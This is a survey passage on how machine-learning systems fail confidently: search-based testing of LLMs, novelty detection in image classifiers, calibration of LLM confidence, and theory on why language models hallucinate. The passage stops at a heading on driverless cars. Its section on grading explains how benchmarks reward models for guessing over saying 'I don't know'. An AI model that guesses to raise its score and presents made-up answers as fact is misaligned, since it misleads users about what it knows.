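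Other recent experiments also distinguish the number of failures found from their variety. In *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026), a search that learned from its results found 2.5 times as many failures per question as random questioning in a meeting assistant based on the GPT-5.2 family. The search in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) found many more failures than random sampling, but both methods covered an average of 78 per cent of the known kinds. Varying the tests is not enough on its own either. In *FATE-VLA* (2026), a study of models that control robots, a search that only spread its tests widely, with no way to learn where failures were likely, had a failure rate within 1.5 percentage points of random testing on most models.

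#### Finding the edges of a group

After finding a failure, a designer may want to know how far the problem extends. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 said Montreal is further north than London, and that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south. Both answers are wrong, and both place the colder city further north. A person can confirm that the two errors are of the same kind, and an algorithm can then choose which other cases to ask the person about.

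Zhang and colleagues tested this on online comments that people had already sorted into groups. Asking about the cases whose group membership the algorithm was least sure of worked best. For one group, this strategy reached 85.8 per cent accuracy with 250 of a possible 12,504 labels. The uncertainty here belongs to the program that draws the boundary, not to the model that makes the errors, so the result is consistent with the finding that a model's uncertainty is a poor guide to its confident errors.

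The experiment also illustrates Lakkaraju and colleagues' second assumption. Some groups, such as comments that mention women or Christians, share obvious vocabulary, and one version of the method learned to recognise them after a few hundred labels. The same version had hardly improved at recognising comments that had made readers sad, which have no such vocabulary, after nearly a thousand labels.

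#### Patterns that arise by chance

Maurer and Bennette asked whether a search had found more errors than expected. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) ask a similar question about patterns in errors. If an auditor compares a model's error rates between long and short questions, between early and late answers, and across forty other properties, some of the differences will look large by chance.

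The method randomly shuffles each property among the questions and recalculates the difference in error rates to see how large a difference chance can produce. A property whose actual difference is larger than this must then show a difference of at least 10 percentage points, in the same direction, on held-out questions.

The first test of the method used 160 questions about linked tables, some of them deliberately made difficult. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 65 per cent of the questions with long chains of lookups wrong, and 7.5 per cent of the others. The method confirmed six patterns, five of them related to those long chains. On samples from two public benchmarks, an established search program reported groups with high error rates, but the new method confirmed none of the patterns it tested.

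That doesn't show that the model's errors on the benchmarks were random. In simulations with samples of the same size, the method confirmed a real difference of 15 percentage points less than 10 per cent of the time. The difference had to be at least 36 points, and 46 on one benchmark, for the method to confirm it 80 per cent of the time. When the simulated data contained no real pattern, the method also gave more false reports than a standard statistical correction. An auditor with about a hundred questions can therefore confirm only very large blind spots, with this method or probably any other.

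A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a question that causes no failure in a few attempts may cause one later. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) uses the results of the first attempts to choose which questions to repeat. None of these searches estimates how many kinds of failure it has missed. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) addresses this gap with an upper bound on the chance that the next session will contain a kind of failure that testers have not yet seen. In its experiments, the bound stayed above the true chance throughout testing in more than 95 per cent of runs.

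## Tests of whether classifiers notice unfamiliar things

The searches for confident errors all rely on somebody to check the answers. A classifier in daily use has nobody checking, so it has to detect unfamiliar inputs itself. Researchers have tested how well classifiers do this, mostly with photographs.

### Leaves and twigs in the net

Every year the US Environmental Protection Agency surveys the insects in a random sample of streams, and experts have to identify each specimen at least to genus. Dietterich's group built the insect classifier to take over this slow work, but it has to assign everything in a net to one of its 54 groups, including leaves, twigs and unfamiliar species.

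This happens because the classifier is trained only to tell the 54 groups apart. It learns boundaries between them, and those boundaries divide up all possible images, including images of leaves. Engineers could instead model what each group looks like, but this usually gives lower accuracy on the known groups.

A classifier sometimes places an unfamiliar object, such as a leaf, near a boundary, where its confidence is low, but it can also place one far from any boundary. Suppose a classifier separates two groups of insects by body length alone. One group is about 10 mm long, the other is about 20 mm, and the boundary is at 15 mm. Confidence rises with distance from the boundary, so the classifier will be more confident about a 60 mm twig than about a typical insect from either group.

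When the team tried rejecting low-confidence images, the *equal error rate* was more than 20 per cent, which Dietterich considered unacceptable. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of known insects rejected equals the share of novel items accepted. At 20 per cent, a netful of 900 known insects and 100 novel items would produce 260 rejections, made up of 180 known insects and 80 novel items. The other 20 novel items would be counted under a wrong name.

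The team then put an anomaly detector in front of the classifier to reject inputs with a high anomaly score A(x). They tested this design on a standard collection of letters, with A and B as the known classes and C to Z as novel ones. Their detector was an *isolation forest*, which splits the training examples at random and gives a high score to any input that a few splits can separate from the rest.

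The gate did better than a rule based on the classifier's confidence. But it had to reject half of the As and Bs to miss fewer than 5 per cent of the novel letters. Liu and colleagues' later guarantee limits how many novel inputs such a gate misses, but not how many familiar ones it rejects.

### Comparing detectors

A detector's error rates depend on its threshold, so researchers compare detectors across all thresholds by plotting the share of novel items each one catches against the share of known items it wrongly rejects. This plot is the *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve. The area under it, or AUROC, equals the probability that a random novel item gets a higher anomaly score than a random known one. For example, if two novel items score 0.9 and 0.4 and two known items score 0.5 and 0.2, the novel item has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC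 is 0.75. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

Most image classifiers are now *deep neural networks*, which use a series of layers to convert an image into a list of numbers called features. For each class, the network computes a weighted sum of the features, called the *logit*, the raw score used to calculate that class's probability. Dietterich's 2024 review includes a test on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The network learned 80 of the classes, and the other 20 were novel.

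| Basis of the anomaly score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Largest logit | 0.72 |
| Entropy of the class probabilities | 0.68 |
| Confidence (largest class probability) | 0.67 |
| Isolation forest on the features | 0.51 |
| Local outlier factor on the features | 0.44 |

The first three methods use the classifier's output, treating an image as novel if its largest logit is low, its probabilities are spread over many classes, or its confidence is low. The last two look for outliers among the features, and did no better than guessing. One of these, the local outlier factor, compares an image's distance from its neighbours with their distances from their own neighbours. Even with the largest logit, the known image scored as more novel than the novel one in 28 per cent of pairs.

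Outlier detection works much better on simple measurements than on the features a deep network learns. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, give the example of a classifier that knows two species of iris with long petals, for which a third species with short petals is an obvious outlier. In a deep network, training pulls the known classes away from the centre of the feature space into separate clusters, while most novel images stay near the centre. The novel images then lie between the known classes, where a search for outliers is likely to miss them.

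The largest logit also keeps information that the confidence loses. Suppose a network with two classes gives one photograph logits of 10 and 5, and another 6 and 1. Its confidence is 0.993 in both cases, because the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. But the second photograph's lower logits suggest that it is a weaker match for what the network has learned.

In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2022) asked whether a better classifier would detect novel classes as well as the many complicated detectors researchers had designed. Across the standard tests, a classifier's accuracy on known classes correlated at 0.95 with its AUROC for novel ones. They then trained ordinary classifiers more carefully, for example for longer and on more varied copies of the images, and used the largest logit to score how familiar each image was. On a test with 20 known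 and 180 novel classes, this raised the AUROC from a previously reported 0.577 to 0.830. With the same training improvements, a leading specialised method did almost exactly as well on average as the ordinary classifiers.

#### How unfamiliar the test images are

A detector's score also depends on which examples researchers choose as novel. Researchers can easily train a network on one collection and test it on another, but Dietterich (2021) argues in lecture slides that this rarely matches real use. A system that reads handwritten postal codes is unlikely to receive pictures of clothes. A new class similar to the known ones, such as another type of stonefly, is a more realistic test.

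Vaze and colleagues built tests by sorting novel classes according to how closely they resembled the known ones. With bird species, using the largest logit to detect novel classes gave an AUROC of 0.883 on the easy classes and 0.793 on the harder, more similar ones. On ImageNet, with 1,000 known classes, the AUROC was 5 to 6 percentage points lower on the harder classes. Increasing the number of novel classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered it by only about 0.6 points. Similarity to the known classes therefore affected the AUROC far more than the number of novel classes did. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for the tendency of networks to confuse very similar novel classes with known ones at high confidence.

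### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer also proposed an explanation for why the largest logit works as well as it does. Their *familiarity hypothesis* is that the network mainly detects the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. The logit for class k is

Σ wⱼₖ × zⱼ, summed over all features j,

where zⱼ is the strength of feature j in the image and wⱼₖ is its weight for that class. Suppose a network trained on animals has features for whiskers and pointed ears. A photograph of a kettle activates few of these features, so all the logits are low. The network may have no feature at all for the spout. In one of their tests, known images strongly activated about 10 features on average, and novel images about 6.

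To find out whether the missing features belonged to the object or the background, Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on eight kinds of object. They blurred the object in each test photograph and left the background sharp. If blurring changes a feature's strength, the feature must depend at least partly on the object. After sorting the features this way, they examined 857 photographs of seven novel kinds of object.

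Nearly all the variation in the novelty score came from features that normally respond to the object and raise the logit. In the photograph that looked most novel, these features responded weakly, which lowered the logit by 6.2 compared with a typical known image. The three other types of feature that respond to blurring lowered it by 1.3 in total.

This result is partly expected, since a large logit is mostly a sum of positive contributions, and a small one usually means some are missing. The logit could also have fallen because the novel objects activated features that count against the predicted class, but those features contributed almost nothing. In the photographs that looked least novel, the familiar features were stronger than in a typical known image, so a detector based on the largest logit would miss these objects.

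If the hypothesis is right, hiding part of a familiar object should also make it look novel. Dietterich and Guyer found an AUROC of only 0.54 when they compared blurred known objects with sharp novel ones, versus 0.67 when both were sharp. A muddy specimen of a known stonefly could therefore easily cause a false alarm.

Extra features cause the opposite error. Dietterich's example is an elephant with wings. It has every feature the network uses to recognise an elephant, so the network labels it "elephant" despite the wings. A novel object can also go undetected beside a familiar one, because the familiar object produces a high logit by itself. Dietterich and Guyer suggest first locating the objects in an image, then scoring each one separately. They deduced both failures from the hypothesis and did not test them, but the failures follow directly from how the score works.

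Animals may have a similar limitation. Dietterich and Guyer cite a 1970 experiment by Blakemore and Cooper, who raised some kittens among only vertical stripes and others among only horizontal ones. When an experimenter shook a vertical rod, the cats raised with vertical stripes played with it and the others ignored it. When the rod was horizontal, the reverse happened.

If the problem is a lack of suitable features, training on more classes should help. Dietterich and Guyer trained one network on 10 known classes from CIFAR-100 and another on the same 10 plus 80 others. They calculated the novelty score from the 10 known classes only and tested both networks on the remaining 10. The extra classes raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886. Novel images still activated fewer features than known ones, so the second network still detected novelty through a lack of familiarity, but with more specific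 features.

### Unknown inputs that look certain

In *Learning and the Unknown*, Boult, Cruz and colleagues (2019) argue that "uncertain is not unknown": a classifier can appear certain about unknown inputs, so rejecting uncertain ones is inadequate. Many detectors are built on the opposite assumption, that a classifier will be uncertain about anything it doesn't know. The paper also argues that adding a "background" class for uninteresting inputs isn't enough.

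*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) extends this criticism to most of the field. Low confidence means that the network is unsure which known label to choose, and unusual features mean that the image is far from the training examples in the ways the network measures. Images from a different source often have these properties, but neither property is the same as coming from a different source.

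Li and colleagues found that methods based on uncertainty can mistake known images for novel ones and vice versa. Some ordinary ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so more than one label could be right and the network is uncertain. When the methods had to distinguish these known images from novel ones, their AUROC was only about 0.6. The networks were also as confident about novel pictures of striped textures as about known images. With the threshold set to accept 95 per cent of known images, the methods also accepted more than 60 per cent of novel ones, on average across 14 networks.

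Detectors that examine a network's features directly can fail too. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95 per cent accuracy, then showed it dogs. The network had not needed to learn to tell dogs from cats, so it gave them nearly the same features. A standard detector that measures distances between features had an AUROC of 0.537.

#### Attempts to repair the detectors

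Some engineers train an *ensemble* of networks and treat disagreement between them as a sign that an input is novel. But networks trained on enough photographs of cats and dogs will all learn much the same boundary between the two, so they may also agree on how to classify an aeroplane. Li and colleagues tested a related method and found that novelty detection got worse as the training set grew. Dietterich and Guyer had already predicted that ensembles would bring only modest improvements unless their members learned different features.

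Another fix is to add an "anything else" class and train the network on examples of it. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It put bottles and cans in that class, since they resemble cups, but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice. A related method trains the network to be uncertain about a large set of outliers. This usually improved detection of unfamiliar things, but it lowered accuracy on altered images of known objects by more than 10 per cent. The method may therefore do more harm than good if the classifier has to work on noisy photographs.

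A *generative* model estimates how probable each input is, so it can be used to flag improbable inputs as novel. However, a better model of the known inputs can be worse at detecting novel ones. Li and colleagues show this with a simple example in which each input is a single number. Known inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and novel inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the known inputs assigns −2 and 2 the same low probability, although −2 is far more likely to be a known input. Its AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far below zero, assigns lower probabilities to larger numbers and reaches 0.92, the best possible AUROC in this example.

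A detector should ideally compare how probable an input is among novel things with how probable it is among known ones. Li and colleagues recommend methods that aim to do this. But the comparison requires the designer to know or assume something about the novel things, as Garov and Chaudhuri's impossibility results also imply.

The criticism convincingly explains why detectors fail, but it doesn't make them useless. In Dietterich's review, the AUROC of the largest logit ranged from 0.73 to 0.91, and a detector at the upper end of that range may be worth using where false alarms do little harm.

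### Large pretrained models

Dietterich hopes that training on as much data as possible will give networks the features they need. A Onewheel might still be a new category for such a network, but the network could represent its shape well enough to separate it from everything familiar. Li and colleagues agree that training on many classes generally helps, and they tested how much it helps using models of increasing size.

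For each model, they trained a simple reference detector on the features of both known and novel images. Real detectors don't have the novel images to train on, so the reference detector's performance roughly indicates the best result the features allow. The largest model they tested was DINOv2 ViT-G/14, which was trained on internet-scale image data. When the novel classes were similar to the known ones, even its reference detector had an AUROC below 0.95, and the best practical method did considerably worse.

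Much of that gap came from irrelevant features. When Li and colleagues selected the features that best separated a particular set of novel images, a distance-based detector improved greatly. But the best features for one set were often poor for another. In one smaller network, choosing features to detect classes similar to the known ones made the detector worse at spotting textures and wildlife. A designer who doesn't know what unfamiliar inputs will appear therefore can't choose the best features in advance.

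Li and colleagues call the reference detector's remaining error "irreducible", which is too strong. The detector can only draw a flat boundary between known and novel features, and a more flexible one might separate them better. DINOv2 dates from 2023, so later models may have better features. But in these tests the error from overlapping features fell very slowly as the models grew, which suggests that size alone won't remove it soon.

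Vaze and colleagues noticed that one pretrained model detected novel classes better than its accuracy would predict, but its earlier training had included some of those classes. When a model has been trained on much of the internet, most test classes are probably new only to the final classifier. These tests may therefore be a fair guide to how the model will handle a fifty-fifth group of insects, which somebody has already photographed, but a poor guide to how it will handle something nobody has recorded, such as COVID-19 before 2019.

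### Classes hidden in the training data

Detectors look for inputs that differ from the training data. Zhao, Zhang and Zhou (2021), in *Exploratory Machine Learning with Unknown Unknowns*, study a case in which the unknown class is already in the training data but is mislabelled. In their example, a community health centre trains a model on its records of patients with coughs and breathing difficulties. The centre has no CT scanner, so its doctors have recorded cases of lung cancer as asthma or pneumonia.

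The next patient with lung cancer will closely resemble earlier patients, so a detector will find nothing unusual. Collecting more records won't help either, because the new ones will have the same wrong labels. The available measurements can't separate the hidden class from the others, so the centre needs a new measurement.

Zhao and colleagues propose starting with a model that can abstain. During training, a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and an abstention carries a penalty of θ, which is less than one half, so the model abstains when its confidence is low. If it still abstains too often after the designer has tried more data and other algorithms, the designer begins to suspect a hidden class. The method then uses a limited budget to try new measurements. It tests each candidate on some of the cases, drops the less useful half, and repeats this until one is left. It then applies a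 second model, which uses the chosen measurement, to the cases on which the first abstained. People can examine the cases that remain unclear to see whether they form a separate class.

One experiment used handwritten digits described by six sets of measurements. The researchers gave the digits in a hidden class the labels of known classes. When the models started with the least informative set, an ordinary model that could abstain was 57.5 per cent accurate. The new method reached 71.1 per cent when it could acquire 10 per cent of the possible extra measurements, and 87.0 per cent when it could acquire 30 per cent. When they started with the most informative set, the new method did no better than the ordinary model (92.5 against 93.4 per cent when it could acquire 30 per cent), because there was little room for improvement.

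The method assumes that confident answers are right. Zhao and colleagues state this assumption and leave hidden classes with confident labels to future work. Their experiments also make the assumption easy to satisfy, because they gave each hidden example one of two known labels at random. The model therefore learned from conflicting labels and was uncertain about such cases. If the doctors had recorded every lung cancer as pneumonia, the model could have learned to make the same mistake with high confidence, and it would not have abstained. The designer also has to include the right measurement among the candidates, so somebody at the health centre must already have thought of a CT scan.

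## Confident errors in large language models

Unlike the insect classifier, a large language model has no fixed list of labels, and it can write "I don't know", which most classifiers cannot do. Dietterich judged in 2024 that its modelled universe nearly matches the known universe, though what it learns may be unreliable.

The first part of this judgement fits categories better than facts. A language model can represent every possible birthday, because it can write every date in the calendar, but it can't learn a birthday that nobody has published. Unlike with a missing insect group, the right answer is among those the model can give, and only the information needed to choose it is missing. An unpublished birthday can therefore be a known unknown in Dietterich's sense, as long as the model gives no single date much probability. Problems arise if the model writes a date anyway, or if it gives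 a wrong date a high probability.

### How to measure confidence in generated text

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a program picks one. The simplest measure of confidence is the probability of the first token of the answer. Later tokens are less informative because they often follow from earlier ones. Once a model has written "Indian" in answer to a question about oceans, "Ocean" is nearly certain to follow, whether or not the answer is right. A variant subtracts the probability of the second most likely token, so a first token at 0.50 scores 0.05 if the second is at 0.45, and 0.48 if the second is at 0.02.

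Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. "Paris" and "It's Paris" should count as agreement, so researchers group the answers by meaning. If there are C groups with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, one version of *semantic entropy* is

−(1/C) × Σ log pᵢ, summed over the groups.

This is 0 when every answer means the same thing, 0.69 for two equally likely meanings and 2.3 for ten.

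Researchers can also ask the model how likely its answer is to be right. This works even when a company doesn't release token probabilities, but the number is generated text. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) compared these reports with token probabilities. The reports predicted whether a model would stick with its answer or abstain better than they predicted whether the answer was true. Still, every model tested abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones.

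*ConfidenceBench* (2026) measured the stated confidence of 15 leading models on 200 questions. It used the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong answer as 0. Lower scores are better. A wrong answer given with confidence 0.9 scores 0.81, while one given with confidence 0.5 scores 0.25. Two models scored better than the human tester, but several models with reasonable accuracy scored worse than calibrated random guessing. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. The comparison with people is weak because it relies on 200 questions and one human tester, but the results are good evidence that a model can be accurate without being well calibrated.

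### Right in one wording, wrong in another

A model may be confidently wrong because it has learned something false. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for confident errors with other causes. They took short factual questions from two public collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and had each model answer each question six times. They counted the correct answer as known if the model gave it all six times.

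The researchers then asked the known questions again after a short introduction. In one version, a child asks for help with a big school project. In the other, two students called Alice and Bob are taking a hard test, and the text contains a few deliberate spelling mistakes. Some answers became wrong, and the researchers measured how certain the model was of each wrong answer. They set the threshold for certainty at the level that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

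Depending on the model and the measure, between 10 and 40 per cent of the wrong answers were above the threshold. Models further trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are, did worse. About a fifth of the errors by the basic Mistral 7B had a probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of those by the instruction-trained version had a probability of at least 0.9. A model with 27 billion parameters did no better than one with 9 billion.

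These errors were a small share of all answers. With the child's introduction, basic Mistral got 691 of 19,607 known TriviaQA questions wrong, or 3.5 per cent. If it was certain about a fifth of those answers, it was both certain and wrong on about one known question in 140. The true rate was probably somewhat higher, because the researchers had removed 10 to 45 per cent of the wrong answers as doubtful.

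The confident errors also tended to recur. With token probability as the measure of confidence, 18 to 36 per cent of the questions that produced a confident error under either introduction did so under both. Random sets of errors of the same size overlapped by only 3 to 13 per cent. This suggests blind spots, although the *least* confident errors also overlapped more than chance would predict.

Some of the six examples printed in the paper are questionable. One model was asked for the measure of the number of species in an area and changed its answer from "biodiversity" to "species richness". The paper counts this as an error, but "species richness" is the correct term. Another model changed its answer about who played the mother in *Lost in Space* from June Lockhart to Molly Parker. Both are right, since Lockhart was in the 1965 series and Parker in the 2018 remake. Three of the six "certain"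 answers had probabilities of 0.31, 0.42 and 0.49, too low to count as confident errors at the τ of 0.65 that Lakkaraju and colleagues used. Other examples are more convincing. One model correctly answered "hydrogen chloride" when asked which gas concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off, but with the introduction it answered "hydrogen" with a probability of 0.98.

#### Sorting errors by knowledge and certainty

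A follow-up, *HACK*, by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), sorts wrong answers into four types:

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| **The model has the right answer** | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| **The model lacks the right answer** | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

The sorting depends on being able to tell what a model knows. The three basic models tested gave either six right answers or none to more than 94 per cent of questions, so known and unknown questions are fairly easy to separate. As a further check, the researchers tried to correct the errors by *steering*. They averaged the model's internal activity over right answers and over wrong ones, and added a multiple of the difference while the model was answering. Steering can't supply a missing fact, so it should work better where the model already has the answer. On TriviaQA it corrected 13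 to 21 per cent of the errors on known questions and 5 to 7 per cent of the others. This supports the distinction, although steering left most errors on supposedly known questions uncorrected.

The new introductions were milder, and some even asked for accuracy. After an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate", Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer for the national animal of Greenland from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. Across models and introductions, 4 to 14 per cent of known answers became wrong, and 9 to 43 per cent of the errors under everyday prompts were made with certainty. Some answers may have changed because the model had fewer examples to follow rather than because of the wording, since the first test included three sample questions with answers and the later prompts included only one.

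Many safeguards withhold an answer when the model's certainty is low. To see how well they handle the worst cases, the researchers computed

certain errors on known questions that the safeguard catches ÷ all such errors.

Methods based on certainty did well on errors in general but much worse by this measure. This is partly by definition, since the researchers selected these errors for their high certainty. The result is more informative for *probes*, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and predict whether its answer is wrong. Their performance fell only slightly on the high-certainty errors, and it improved when the researchers included more of these errors in the training data. The model's internal activity therefore sometimes contains signs of an error that its output probabilities don't show. However, people who use a chatbot over the internet can't use probes,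 because they can't read its internal activity.

#### Consistency in current models

All the models in these two papers are small and old by current standards. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 much newer models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants.

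The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family. They solved every family when one success in four was enough, so they could answer the questions but didn't do so reliably. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

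Much of the drop may come from requiring several right answers at once. Four independent answers, each with a 97 per cent chance of being right, will all be right only about 89 per cent of the time. The questions are also harder for models than ordinary easy questions, because the researchers built each family from a question that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries.

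*Humanity's First Exam* measures consistency, not confidence. A model that miscounts the mugs on one try in ten may or may not express doubt when it does. Occasional errors like this are easier to catch than recurring ones, because asking again usually produces a different answer.

### Facts that appear once

Simhi and colleagues focused on cases where a model already knows the answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why models also make up answers they don't know. In the paper's opening example, DeepSeek-V3 was asked to give the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, only if it knew the date. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

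A language model first goes through *pretraining*, in which an algorithm adjusts the model until the probabilities it gives to text match those of a huge collection of documents. Kalai and colleagues prove that this produces false statements even if every document is true. They prove this by comparing writing with the easier task of checking whether a statement is valid.

Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones, with sizes |V| and |E|. The checking test draws half its items from the true training text and half at random from E. Any language model can take this test if we accept a statement whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The theorem is that

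rate of false output ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ is the difference between the share of real text and the share of the model's own output to which the model assigns a probability above the cut-off. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if it were large, the model could fit the text better just by raising or lowering the probabilities of all the statements above the cut-off.

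The proof considers the two mistakes a checker can make, which are accepting a false statement and rejecting a true one. Each accepted falsehood has a probability above 1/|E|, so the share of falsehoods that the checker accepts can't exceed the probability that the model writes an accepted falsehood. Now suppose the checker rejects a tenth of the true text. If δ is zero, a tenth of the model's output must also fall at or below the 1/|E| cut-off. Valid statements can make up only a little of that tenth, since there are |V| of them with a probability of at most 1/|E| each, so nearly all the rest is false. Half the test items are true and half are false, so the share of falsehoods accepted and the share of true text rejected add up to twice the checker's error rate on the test.

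#### The bound for birthdays

Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other facts, so a checker can only guess about people who don't appear in the training text. For arbitrary facts like these, the theorem leads to a bound based on singletons, which extends an earlier result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* to cover questions and "I don't know" answers. Let N be the number of training examples and s the share of them that contain the only answer to their question. With probability at least 99 per cent,

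rate of false output ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays, |E| is 364.

Suppose the training text states birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of these statements are the only mention of a particular person's birthday. Then s is 0.2. About 20 per cent of further questions from the same source will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen, by the same reasoning as in the Good–Turing estimate. The singletons only indicate how many birthdays are missing. They needn't cause errors themselves, since the model may have memorised them.

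The corrections matter when there is less text. With s at 0.2 and δ at zero, the bound gives these figures:

| Birthday statements in the training text | Minimum rate of false answers |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | No guarantee |
| 1 million | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 18.0% |

Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model has an error rate of at most about s, which is 20.1 per cent in the last case, so the lower bound could not be much higher.

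However, the theorem is about false statements, which need not be confident errors. If a person's birthday was not in its training data, a model could give each of the 365 dates a probability of about 0.3 per cent. Whatever date it writes will almost certainly be wrong, but its token probabilities correctly show that it was guessing, so this is not a confident error under the definition with τ. A reader who sees only "7 March" can't tell that the model was guessing, because the text doesn't show the low probability.

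The bound also leaves out many errors that models make with high confidence. It assumes the training text is true, but real text repeats popular misconceptions, and a model can learn those from thousands of documents. Other errors occur because the model is poor at the task. DeepSeek-V3 was asked ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 each time. A reasoning model from the same company spelled the word out letter by letter and counted one D.

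The theorem also does not make invented facts inevitable. A program that looks up answers in a fixed database, and otherwise writes "I don't know", never invents facts. This is consistent with the bound because the program's output no longer matches the training text, which makes δ large. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also says that invented facts are not inevitable, and adds that no model can reach 100 per cent accuracy because some questions have no available answer.

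### Paying for "I don't know"

After pretraining, developers train models further to make them more useful, and could teach them to abstain at this stage. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining.

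Suppose two models can each correctly answer 70 of 100 questions. The first abstains on the other 30, while the second guesses and gets 6 right. The usual grading gives them 70 and 76 points, so the second model scores higher despite giving 24 false answers.

The proposed remedy is to state a confidence target, t, in each question's instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has probability c of being right can then expect

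c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when c is above t. With t at 0.75, each wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) The first model still has 70 points, and the second now has 76 − 72 = 4. Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks to adopt this rule, since a few separate tests of hallucination wouldn't outweigh all the others that reward guessing.

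The arithmetic is correct, but the rule doesn't prevent the errors that *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* describes. A model that gives hydrogen a probability of 0.98 should answer even with t at 0.9, and it will lose 9 points despite having had no reason to abstain. The rule can deter only guesses that the model is able to recognise as guesses. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their scheme treats a slightly wrong date and a dangerous medical falsehood as equally bad, and it has no place for a partial answer such as "sometime in autumn". Access to a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a model that finds nothing still gains by guessing.

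It is also uncertain how much of the problem grading causes. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the 2025 paper he co-wrote, Vempala describes the work as entirely theoretical. The paper doesn't compare models trained under the two scoring rules. The version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), includes a case study of four leading models. They abstained more as t rose, as the argument implies. But with t at 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored lower than a program that always abstains.

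#### Whether models follow the rule

A rise in abstention doesn't show that a model is comparing its confidence, c, with the threshold, t. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, distinguished between the two using 1,000 short questions and 12 versions of small open models, taken from different stages of their training. The prompt stated the *Nature* paper's form of the rule, in which a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns t and a wrong answer earns 0. Under this form too, answering has the higher expected score only when c is above t.

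With t at 0.75, the models abstained on an average of 20 per cent of questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", the figure rose to 91 per cent. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models abstain more often, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the added line and by 5.5 points without it. Offering the phrase therefore affected abstention far more than changing the stakes did.

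Poor self-knowledge can't be the whole explanation. In another test, Moon told the models the probability that a proposed answer was correct and asked only whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring t, the models averaged 0.04. Larger models may do better, as the four in the *Nature* paper did, but they can also misjudge the target. Moon cites a test in which GPT-4o abstained on 47 per cent of questions when the stated threshold was only 10 per cent.

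A designer can instead apply the threshold outside the model. Moon had the models judge whether their own answers were correct, used labelled questions to convert those judgements into calibrated probabilities, and released an answer only if its probability was above t. Raising t therefore never increases the number of answers. With t at 0.5, this method did better than the "I abstain" line when Moon calibrated it on the test questions themselves. But when Moon calibrated it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, another set of factual questions, it did worse than the line with t at 0.75. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) reviews earlier evidence that confidence becomes unreliable when the subject of the questions changes.

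The same paper points out that a conformal guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, not as a share of the answers given. Suppose a system receives 1,000 questions, abstains on 900 and gets 50 of the other 100 wrong. It has answered only 5 per cent of the questions wrongly, but half the answers its users receive are false.

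## What driverless cars have met on the road

A moving car has to do something even when its software can't tell what is ahead, whereas a language model that lacks an answer can abstain. Regulators investigate the worst outcomes, so accident and recall records can show both what a system represented and what its designers knew.

### Tempe, 18 March 2018

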